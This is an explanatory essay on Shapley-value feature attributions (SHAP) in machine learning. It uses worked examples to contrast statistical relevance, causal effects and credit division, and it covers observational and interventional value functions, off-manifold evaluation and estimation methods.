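# Shapley-value feature attributions: statistical relevance, causation and the division of credit

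## What a Shapley attribution is and what it is asked to explain

A Shapley attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by assigning a signed number to each input feature. The numbers add up to the difference between that output and an average output. The method comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might share it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out the method's central formula in 1953. Its best-known form in machine learning is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is both a family of methods and a software package.

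Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 using two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant has a steady job and whether the applicant's debts are low. It gives 20 points to people with neither, 40 to people with only the job, 30 to people with only the low debts, and 90 to people with both. For an applicant with both, a SHAP chart starts at 45, adds a bar of +25 for the job and a bar of +20 for the low debts, and ends at 90.

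This kind of chart is called a waterfall plot. According to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the chart starts at the model's expected output over a background dataset, and each row moves the total up or down by one feature's contribution until it reaches the output for the case in hand. The expected output is called the base value, and the population of inputs it is averaged over is the background distribution. Here the background is all the lender's applicants. Half of them have steady jobs, half have low debts, and the two features are independent, so the four combinations are equally common and the base value is the average of 20, 40, 30 and 90, which is 45.

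### The game behind the chart

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule v that gives a number to every coalition, or subset of the players. The number is what the coalition can earn on its own. In an example from Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), some players hold a left glove and others a right one. A pair is worth a dollar, and an unpaired glove is worth nothing.

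A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which the coalition's worth rises when that player joins. The player's Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all the orders in which the players could join. If one player has a left glove, another has a right glove, and a pair is worth a dollar, whoever joins second contributes the whole dollar and whoever joins first contributes nothing, so each player's Shapley value is 50 cents. If a third player has another right glove, the owner of the left glove contributes a dollar unless they join first, which happens in a third of the orders, so their Shapley value is two thirds of a dollar. Each owner of a right glove gets a sixth of a dollar.

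A Shapley attribution treats a model's features as players in a game and the model's output as their payoff. A model normally needs all its inputs, so we need a rule for the payoff when only some features are present. This rule is the value function, v(S), where S is the coalition of present features. In the lender's case, v(S) is the average score of applicants who share our applicant's values on the features in S. Other value functions give different results when features are correlated, but the lender's two features are not, so the choice makes no difference here.

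With no feature present, v is the base value, 45. With only the job present it is the average of 40 and 90, which is 65. With only the low debts present it is the average of 30 and 90, which is 60. With both it is 90. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction in front looks worse than it is: it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orders, and each gets a weight of one half.

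| Order of joining | The job adds | The low debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Job, then low debts | 65 − 45 = 20 | 90 − 65 = 25 |
| Low debts, then job | 90 − 60 = 30 | 60 − 45 = 15 |
| Average | 25 | 20 |

The two averages are the bars in the chart, and they sum to 45, the difference between the base value and the applicant's score. The job contributes more when it comes second, because the model adds far more to the score for a job and low debts together than for either alone. Any single order would therefore favour one of the features, and averaging over all orders avoids having to pick an order.

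A method that might seem simpler, removing one feature at a time from the full set and recording how far the output falls, can give zero credit to features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, showed this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two parts is 1. If either part is hidden, the other still guarantees a 1, so removing one part at a time gives both of them zero. The Shapley calculation goes through all the coalitions, including the one in which both parts are hidden. There the chance of a 1 is three quarters, and knowing either part raises it to certainty. The part that joins first therefore adds a quarter and the other adds nothing, and averaging over the two orders gives each part an eighth.

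The base value, the marginal contributions and the attributions all depend on the background. Suppose the lender uses the same model but compares our applicant only with people who have neither a job nor low debts. The applicant's score is still 90, but the base value drops to 20. The marginal contributions become 20 and 60 for the job, and 10 and 50 for the low debts, so the attributions are now +40 for the job and +30 for the low debts.

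### From Shapley to SHAP

In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Shapley asked what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player and showed that three axioms determine a single answer. Statisticians used the idea long before it was applied to individual predictions. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) trace this use to proposals of 1987 and 2001 for dividing a linear regression's explained variance among its predictors. Štrumbelj and Kononenko then applied the idea to single outputs of any classifier, treating the feature values of one case as a coalition that shifts the prediction away from what would be expected if none of them were known. Lundberg and Lee presented a forerunner of SHAP, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), as an extension of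 that work. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), they showed that six existing methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per feature. They proved that, once a way of representing absent features is chosen, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable, and they called the result SHAP.

Exact computation is slow because a model with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Some models allow shortcuts. In a linear model with independent features, for instance, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the mean. For neural networks in general the problem is #P-hard, which computer scientists regard as harder than NP-hard. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) ran the SHAP package's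 exact algorithm, which goes through every coalition, on networks trained on tabular data. It ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor beyond 2²⁰ coalitions. Their own method groups coalitions and computes guaranteed bounds for each group. It reached exact values for up to 2²⁵ coalitions, taking about five minutes for the largest case.

Most users therefore estimate the numbers from a sample of coalitions or orders. An estimate can be wrong, sometimes badly when features interact strongly, but the quantity being estimated has a settled definition. More computing reduces the error but doesn't settle what the quantity means, which remains open even for the lender's exact values of 25 and 20.

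### Three questions put to one chart

People bring at least three different questions to a chart like the lender's:

- Why did the model give this output?
- Why is the outcome in the world as it is? (Why do applicants like this one repay their loans?)
- What would change the output?

The difference between association and intervention shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose half of another lender's applicants have savings. Of the people with savings, 80% own a home and 90% repay. Of the people without, 20% own a home and 50% repay. Suppose also that owning a home has no effect on repayment, so that within each group owners and non-owners repay at the same rate. Owners will still repay more often than non-owners overall, 82% against 58%, because most owners have savings. This is an association, found by comparing people as they are, without changing who owns a home.

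An intervention sets a value from outside. If a benefactor gave a home to every applicant, with or without savings, 70% would repay, the same share as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(repay | owns) is the probability of repayment among people who happen to own a home, here 0.82. P(repay | do(owns)) is the probability of repayment if every applicant were given one, here 0.70.

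A causal graph shows the assumptions behind such a calculation, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Here, one arrow runs from savings to home ownership and another from savings to repayment, but none connects home ownership and repayment. The benefactor's gift is an intervention on home ownership, so it deletes the arrow from savings to home ownership without changing anyone's savings. We could not infer this graph from data on ownership and repayment alone, because the data would look the same if owning a home did make people repay.

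Suppose this lender now trains a model on home ownership alone, without data on savings. A well-fitted model gives owners 82 points and everyone else 58. The base value is 70, and an owner's chart has a single bar of +12.

The bar is hard to fault as an explanation of why the model gave 82, because the form listed the applicant as an owner and the model uses only the form. One can test this by intervention, since anyone can edit the model's input and no hidden cause can interfere between input and output. The same bar is wrong as an explanation of why the applicant repays, because owning the home has no effect on repayment. The bar also misstates how much the score would change if the applicant were not an owner. Editing "owner" to "non-owner" lowers the score by 24 points, twice the height of the bar, because the bar measures the distance from the average applicant.

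SHAP values from realistic software are easily mistaken for causal effects. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service with a known causal graph and trained a standard tree-based model to predict who would renew. The SHAP values showed that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made renewal slightly less likely. The pattern arose from a hidden variable, the customer's need for the product. Customers who needed it more used it more, met more bugs, reported more of the bugs they met, and were also more likely to renew. SHAP also gave larger discounts lower values, although the true effect of a discount was small and positive. This happened because the sales staff offered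 big discounts to customers who did not much need the product. For one feature, the state of the economy, SHAP did match the causal effect. That feature was independent of all the others in the simulation, measured or hidden.

A model built to forecast revenue should use bug reports, because customers who report bugs do renew more often. The problem arises when somebody reads the chart as advice, as in Dillon and colleagues' example of telling the head of engineering to add bugs.

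An attribution can mislead people about how to change an input even when they only want to change the model's output. Kumar and colleagues give a model with a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the attribution is +2. Any change to this person's x would lower the output, which is highest at x = 1, even though a positive attribution for an above-average x could suggest raising x further. The SHAP documentation gives an example from income data in which a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers one person's predicted chance of earning over $50,000. That person's chart cannot show what a different capital gain would do, but a plot across many people shows that small gains predict lower incomes than no gain at all.

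Kumar and colleagues observe that Shapley attributions explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output, which is a narrower, contrastive question than why the model gave this output. They also note that the average may be a result no input produces. For example, the first lender's base value is 45, but no applicant scores 45. An applicant who scored 40 and wants to know why they didn't score 90 is asking about a different contrast.

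### Explanation, relevance or credit

The people who developed and promoted Shapley values have described them in different terms. Lundberg and Lee present them as explanations, opening their paper with the need to understand why a model makes a certain prediction. The SHAP documentation describes a feature's Shapley value as the impact of the evidence that the feature provides. Evidence is a matter of statistical relevance, and a fact is statistically relevant to an outcome when the outcome's probability differs between cases with that fact and cases in general. Shapley wrote of "apportionment" and "fair division" when he divided a harvest between a landlord and the peasants who work the land. He wanted a reasonable way to share the crop and was not trying to explain its size.

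A set of attributions that sums correctly might explain the output, show which features are relevant to it, or only divide credit by a rule. The arithmetic is equally consistent with all three. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution narrowly as splitting a prediction into one number per feature, and distinguish it from explanation in the broad sense and from the causal effect of a feature. They hold that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions that define them. This seems right, but each set of assumptions might still support one of the stronger readings.

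Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists who used the SHAP package. Many of them did not accurately understand what its output represents but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

Philosophers and biologists argued over both halves of the problem before SHAP existed. Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, once held that explaining an event means assembling the factors statistically relevant to it, a view he later gave up. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, their joint effect cannot be divided into shares. The first lender's model is the kind of case Lewontin had in mind. An applicant with a job and low debts scores 70 points more than one with neither. The job alone adds 20 points and low debts alone add 10. The other 40 appear only when the applicant has both, and it is not obvious that any of them belong to the job.

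## Two ways of removing a feature: observational and interventional value functions

The first lender's value function averaged the scores of applicants who share the known values. Another rule would substitute those values into every applicant's data and average the new scores. The two rules give the same results for that lender, but in most real data the features are correlated, and the rules can then give different answers even about which features matter.

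Let x be the case we want to explain, X a random case from the background distribution, S a coalition of features, and S̄ the features outside it. The observational value function is

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

This is the average output among cases that match ours on the features in S. The interventional value function is

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

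In the interventional version, we fix the features in S at our case's values and draw the others from their joint distribution, regardless of those values. Many papers call the observational version "conditional" and the interventional version "marginal."

Suppose the data are in a table. For the observational value, we delete every row that differs from our case on S and average the model's output over the remaining rows. For the interventional value, we keep every row, overwrite the columns in S with our case's values, and average the model's output over the edited rows.

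Both calculations take the values of all the absent features from the same row. Drawing each value separately is a different rule, and it can change even the base value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The average output is 0.5, but it falls to 0.25 if we draw the two features separately.

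### Comparing with a single baseline

If the background contains only one case, x′, the interventional value function becomes

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley. The first lender's comparison with people who had neither a job nor low debts was an example.

Interventional attributions are the average of the baseline attributions over all the cases in the background. This is because the interventional value function is itself an average of single-baseline ones, and the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of v. We can check this with the first lender's four equally common kinds of applicant:

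| Baseline applicant has | Job | Low debts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +40 | +30 |
| Job only | 0 | +50 |
| Low debts only | +60 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +25 | +20 |

The averages are the bars in the lender's original chart.

A single baseline is easy to compute with, and one can choose it to suit the question. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. But a careless choice can produce meaningless attributions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare two equivalent linear models, one coding men as 0 and the other as 1. With a baseline of all zeros, being male gets an attribution of 0 in the first model and −10 in the second, even though the man and the prediction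 are the same.

### A model that ignores one of its features

When the features are independent, the observational and interventional value functions are equal. The values in S then give no information about the features outside S, so those features have the same distribution whether we draw them from the matching cases or from all cases.

A small example shows the effect of correlation. Let the model be f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not depend on x₂. Each feature is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and q is the probability that x₁ = 1 given that x₂ = 1. The output we want to explain is f(1, 1) = 1, and the base value is 1/2.

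| Features present | Observational v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | q | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x₂ alone is present. For the observational column, we look only at cases where the second coin shows 1, and in those the first coin shows 1 with probability q. For the interventional column, we set the second input to 1 in every case, which doesn't change the probability that the first coin shows 1.

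There are two orders of joining, so the observational attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[\left(1-\tfrac12\right) + (1-q)\right] = \tfrac34 - \tfrac q2$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[\left(q-\tfrac12\right) + (1-1)\right] = \tfrac12\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

At q = 0.9 the observational attributions are 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. The interventional attributions are 0.5 and 0 for any q. At q = 1/2 the coins are independent and the two methods agree. At q = 1 the coins always match, and the observational method gives each of them 0.25, although the model uses only the first. At q = 0.1 the observational attributions are 0.7 and −0.2, because a 1 on the second coin is evidence that the first shows 0.

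The second coin carries information about the output. Someone who sees only that it shows 1 should raise their expectation of the output from 0.5 to 0.9, while someone who has already seen the first coin should not change theirs. The attribution of 0.2 is the average of these two changes, 0.4 and 0. Reading it as an effect of the second input on the output would be a mistake, because changing that input never changes the output.

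### Linear models

For a linear model with coefficients β, the interventional attribution of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where μᵢ is the feature's mean. When feature i joins, we replace its average value with its actual value, which changes the output by the same amount whichever features are already present. The formula therefore holds even when the features are correlated. A feature at its average value gets no credit, however large its coefficient.

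Observational attributions mix the coefficients. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the case of two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$$

If β₁ is zero, the model does not use the first feature, but that feature still gets an attribution of ρβ₂x₁/2. The same formula applies to the coins once we rescale them to have mean 0 and variance 1, with ρ = 2q − 1.

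This happens with real data too. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index, which they left out of the model, had an interventional attribution of zero but got substantial observational credit because it is correlated with features in the model. Adding it to the list of features to be explained also reduced the relative importance of the others, although the model had not changed.

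Observational value functions can credit a feature that the model does not use. Researchers disagree about whether this is useful, and both sides appeal to fairness. Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out that a model may still depend on a sensitive feature through correlated ones after its developers exclude it, and that observational attributions can reveal this. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who sees credit for an excluded feature will wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Both are right, because a non-zero observational attribution can come from the model's use of a feature or merely from the feature's correlation with others the model uses, and the attribution alone does not show which.

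### The causal argument for the interventional choice

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational value function. Because this was hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional one, on the simplifying assumption that features are independent. Three Amazon researchers, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation had been the right quantity all along, and that attempts to "improve" the software by moving it closer to the definition were misguided. Their argument has four premises:

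1. We want to explain the model's output, and not the real-world outcome it predicts.
2. A person's real features and the values entered into the model are separate variables, even though they normally match.
3. The entered values cause the output and do not cause one another.
4. A coalition's worth is the expected output when we set its entered values and leave the other entered values as they would have been.

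Suppose we set the entered values in S. In the causal graph, this deletes the arrows that run to them from the person's real features. The entered values were correlated only because the real features were, so the ones we set are no longer correlated with the rest. The rest keep their usual joint distribution. In Pearl's notation,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

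and the right-hand side is the interventional value function. We don't need to know how the real features affect one another.

The derivation is valid, so any objection has to be to a premise. A scientist who uses the model only as a tool for studying something else may reject the aim of explaining the model's output. Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that they are discussing causation inside the computer, and they do not claim that their method answers the scientist's question.

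*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) objects to separating the real features from the entered values. Its example is a model that takes season and temperature as inputs to predict bicycle rentals but uses only temperature. An autumn day and a winter day, both at 13 degrees, get identical interventional attributions. Heskes and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. More generally, interventional attributions count only a feature's direct effect on the output, so they give no credit to a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that works entirely through other features. This is a good reason to want another kind of explanation as well, but a weaker reason to reject the separation, since the model gives both days the same prediction and would still do so if we changed the season on its input.

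It is hard to dispute that the entered values cause the output, but the claim that they do not cause one another can be false. If the software calculates body mass index from the height and weight that a user enters, and the model takes all three as inputs, changing the weight on the form changes two of the model's inputs. Janzing and colleagues do not discuss such cases. Their argument still applies if we choose to intervene after the software has calculated the index, but a user who thinks of the form as the input might reasonably choose to intervene on the form instead.

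Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. One objection is that setting some values while leaving others alone creates combinations that never occur, such as a fourteen-year-old with a driving licence. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, not a flaw in the principle. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the causal reading but avoids inputs far from the data.

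A deeper objection is that we could also measure a coalition's worth by what we learn from its values, without setting anything. Rozenfeld replies that this treats correlation as causation. In the coin example at q = 0.9, if x₁ always joins first, as though it caused x₂, the observational attributions are 0.5 and 0. If x₂ always joins first, as though it caused x₁, they are 0.1 and 0.4. The Shapley value averages these to 0.3 and 0.2, which Rozenfeld interprets as a blend of two causal accounts that may both be false. But this is an error only if someone reads the numbers causally, and a person who wants to know what can be learned about the output from the second coin has made no causal assumption.

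The experiments by Janzing and colleagues cannot settle the choice between the two value functions. They used linear models with simulated data and with smartphone measurements of human activity, took βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the correct attribution, and found that interventional estimates came closer to it than observational ones. That formula is the interventional attribution for a linear model, so anyone who doubts the interventional choice will also doubt that the formula gives the correct attribution.

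The argument succeeds for its starting question, how the values entered into the model produced its output. It does not show that observational attributions are wrong about what we can infer from a feature.

### Interventions on inputs and interventions on the world

The word "interventional" can easily mislead. Chen, Covert and colleagues stress that the intervention changes the numbers given to the model, not the things those numbers describe, and they prefer the name "marginal" for this reason.

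An interventional value function describes what happens to the model's score when we edit the forms. With the second lender's model, writing "owner" on every form would raise the average score from 70 to 82, although giving everyone a home would not make anyone more likely to repay.

The two kinds of intervention can differ even in their effect on the model's output. Suppose somebody looks at the second coin and then places the first coin to match it nine times out of ten. Turning the second coin to 1 would raise the model's expected output to 0.9, because the first coin would usually match it. Typing a 1 into the model's second input leaves the expected output at 0.5. Heskes and colleagues call value functions that include such indirect effects "causal".

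*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) writes the interventional value function with Pearl's do-operator, and Heskes and colleagues use the same notation for their causal value function. But the intervention is on the model's inputs in the first and on the real features in the second.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither value function is better in general. They recommend the interventional one for attributions that are "true to the model" and the observational one for attributions that are "true to the data", and they offer a case for each.

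They support the interventional choice with an example from consumer lending. They trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant they ranked the features by attribution, then replaced the top-ranked features with their average values one at a time, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking included some features near the top that had little or no effect on the model's output.

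The experiment is a fair illustration, but its result was almost guaranteed. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so moving a feature to its mean lowers them by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the interventional attribution. Changing features in order of this attribution therefore lowers the log odds at least as fast as any other ranking. The experiment also measures only the model's prediction, not whether an applicant who made these changes would be more likely to repay.

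Their argument for the observational choice uses an example from biology. They took gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a kind of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. When they ranked the genes by average size of attribution, the observational ranking included more of the 40 genes than the interventional one at every cutoff.

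The coin example suggests why. If the lasso drops a true gene and keeps a correlated one, the dropped gene gets no interventional credit but can still get observational credit. But an irrelevant gene correlated with a true one also gets observational credit, just as home ownership would for predicting repayment. Being true to the data means reflecting its correlations, which need not reveal causes. Spreading credit helped in this simulation because it recovered more true genes near the top of the list than it displaced, but it might not with a different pattern of correlations.

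Changing the model worked about as well as changing the value function. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained an elastic net, a regression that tends to share weight among correlated features, and its interventional attributions recovered more true genes than the lasso's. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the preparatory calculations for the observational attributions took six hours on a laptop. This is a strong practical reason for scientists using linear models to look for a better model before trying a different value function.

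### What current software computes

The interventional value function is much easier to estimate, since it only requires running the model on edited rows. The observational one requires rows that match the case being explained, and there may not be any. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, a height few others in a dataset will share exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when every one of a person's values is unique, whichever feature joins first leaves only that person's own row and so gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature an equal share. Software therefore has to count near matches or model how the features depend on one another, and these approaches give different attributions.

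Chen, Covert and colleagues sorted 24 algorithms by how they remove features and how they keep the computation manageable. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator from Lundberg and Lee's paper, uses the interventional value function. For models built from decision trees, the SHAP package has, since version 0.47, defaulted to the interventional method if the user supplies background data and to a "path-dependent" method otherwise. The Python package shapiq uses the path-dependent method for trees unless the user chooses the interventional one.

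The path-dependent method needs no background data. Where a tree splits on an absent feature, the software follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went down each. Chen, Covert and colleagues classify this as an approximation to the observational value function, but the approximation can be rough. A tree for the coin example would split only on x₁, so the method would give the interventional answer, 0.5 and 0, however strongly the coins were correlated. Users who want observational attributions can use specialised software such as the shapr package, which offers a broad range of estimators according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

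Researchers do not agree on which choice is standard. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional value function the most common. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), published a few months earlier, says the observational version has become standard.

Recent taxonomies include other options besides the observational and interventional value functions. Sarpong and Commey also list single-baseline value functions, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the same three-way division. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) sort the options by what replaces an absent feature. The replacement may be a reference, such as a fixed baseline or a uniform draw from the feature's range, or it may come from the data, as in the observational and interventional versions.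 It may also come from cases chosen by the model's output, which suits questions such as why the model rejected this applicant when it approved others.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested eight versions on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews. The reviewers were no more accurate with any of the versions than with no explanation, but explanations made them more confident. They had to judge whether each case was risky, so we can't tell from the result whether any version helped them understand the model.

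## Evaluating a model on inputs that do not occur

An interventional value function runs the model on edited rows, some of which describe cases that do not exist. If half of a hospital's patients are men and we write "pregnant" into every row, half the edited rows describe pregnant men. Mase, Owen and Seiler warn in *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data* that such inputs can be physically or even logically impossible. For example, if we take a bank customer's highest balance of the year from one row and the lowest from another, the lowest can exceed the highest.

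This can happen whenever features depend on one another. Real cases then fill only part of the space of possible inputs. Researchers call that part the data manifold, and an edited row can fall outside it.

A trained model produces an output for a six-foot infant, but no data constrain that output. Training selects a function that fits the training cases, and many functions may fit them equally well but differ elsewhere. Testing the model on new patients won't reveal these differences, because the new patients don't include six-foot infants either.

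### Two models that agree on every patient

Suppose half of the hospital's women are pregnant, and the hospital wants to score every patient's risk of a blood clot. Pregnant women should get 50 and everyone else 10, so the average score is 20. A "pregnancy-only" model gives 50 to anyone who is pregnant and 10 to everyone else. A "sex-first" model is a decision tree that gives every man 10 and uses pregnancy only to score women. The two models agree on every patient in the hospital, but the pregnancy-only model would give a pregnant man 50 and the sex-first model would give him 10.

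For a pregnant woman, the interventional value functions are:

| Features present | Pregnancy-only model | Sex-first model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Sex | 20 | 20 |
| Pregnancy | 50 | 30 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

The columns differ only when pregnancy alone is present, because half the edited rows are then pregnant men. Her pregnancy gets +30 and her sex gets 0 in the pregnancy-only model, compared with +20 and +10 in the sex-first model. If another model also agreed on every real patient but gave pregnant men a score of 90, her pregnancy would get +40 and her sex −10, and her chart would seem to show that being a woman lowered her score.

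The observational attributions are +25 for pregnancy and +5 for sex in all three models, because they depend only on the scores of real patients.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the general pattern. If an expression equals zero for every real case, we can add any multiple of it to the model without changing any real output. Here, if we code each feature as 0 or 1, "male × pregnant" is zero for every patient. Adding 40 times that product to the pregnancy-only model raises a pregnant man's score to 90, and subtracting the same amount lowers it to 10.

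*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features with mean 0 are always equal, and the model subtracts one from the other. The model outputs zero for every real case, as a model with no features would. But by the formula for linear models, a case where both features equal 3 gets interventional attributions of +3 and −3.

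The dependence on off-manifold outputs also lets someone who controls a model manipulate its attributions without noticeably changing how it treats real cases.

### The extrapolation argument

The best-known criticism of off-manifold evaluation concerns permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the model predicts. In Ewald and colleagues' example, shuffling one of the two features raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, although neither feature is related to the outcome.

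Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, explain why such scores mislead. If two features are strongly correlated, few or no training cases combine a high value of one with a low value of the other. Shuffling one column produces many such combinations. The model's outputs there depend mostly on how its learning method extrapolates, so the importance score partly measures extrapolation. They add that some implementations of Shapley values also break the correlation between features and can mislead in a similar way.

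*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports simulations of the problem. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and five of the features had a weight of 1. When all ten features were independent, linear regressions, random forests and neural networks all ranked them correctly. When two of the five equally weighted features had a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and neural networks placed the correlated pair above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

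A simpler simulation, in which the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features, showed where the forests' errors came from. A tree predicts by averaging the training cases that fall in the same "leaf", or region of the input space. Where there are no data, the leaf extends into regions that have some, so the prediction may be based on cases very different from the one being predicted. Shuffling the irrelevant feature moves cases into these empty regions and changes their predictions, which makes the feature look important. With neural networks, the problem was instead that outputs varied far more from one trained network to the next in regions without data.

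Hooker and colleagues want to know how important a feature is in the true relationship between features and outcome. They say they are not conducting a "model audit", which takes the trained model as fixed and summarises its behaviour. This limits what their argument shows, because if a forest responds to an irrelevant feature in a region with no data, a high importance score describes the forest correctly even though it overstates the feature's importance in the true relationship.

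Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing a feature's replacement values from cases that resemble the original on the other features, or retraining the model without the feature's information, and ideally doing both. Either approach requires fitting another model, which is why they say that every measure of importance takes extra work. The choice of method can also change the results. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled its values, but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling, presumably because other features carried much of the same information.

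Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that extrapolation errors affect all non-trivial measures of this kind, and they propose three new methods to reduce or eliminate these errors.

### Staying on the manifold

Observational attributions avoid impossible inputs in principle, but somebody has to estimate how the absent features are distributed given the known ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, modified KernelSHAP to do this in four ways:

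- Assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which gives a formula for the absent ones.
- Keep each feature's own distribution but describe the dependence between features with a normal one (a "Gaussian copula").
- Take the absent values from the training cases most similar to ours on the known features, giving closer cases more weight.
- Use similar cases when up to three features are known, and one of the two formulas when more are known.

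The combined approach makes sense because close matches become scarce as the number of known features grows. If the definition of "close" widens until every case counts equally, the third method becomes the original KernelSHAP.

They tested these methods on simulated data, for which they could compute the true observational attributions. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, the original KernelSHAP was less accurate than all the alternatives when the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a harder test, with ten skewed features and a tree-based model, the original KernelSHAP had an average error of 1.182. The error fell to 0.377 when they assumed a normal distribution, 0.307 when they used similar cases, and 0.199 when they combined the two. TreeSHAP, the SHAP package's method for trees, had an error of 1.181, although its developers had intended it to account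 for some of the dependence between features.

The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues applied the combined method to a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, and sorted the features into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most according to the combined method lowered it most according to the original KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the true attributions for this customer, so the simulations are the main reason to trust the combined method.

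These simulations show which method best estimates observational attributions, but not whether observational attributions are the right ones to want.

Frye and colleagues developed two estimators for larger problems. One trains a generative neural network to fill in the absent features with realistic values. The other trains a "surrogate" network, which sees only some of a case's features and learns to predict the original model's output for the whole case. The best such prediction, as measured by squared error, is the average output among cases with the same known values, which is the observational value function. Their measure of error was therefore the mean squared difference between the model's full output and each method's estimate from part of the input:

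| Data | Interventional | Generative | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (age) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census (income) | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

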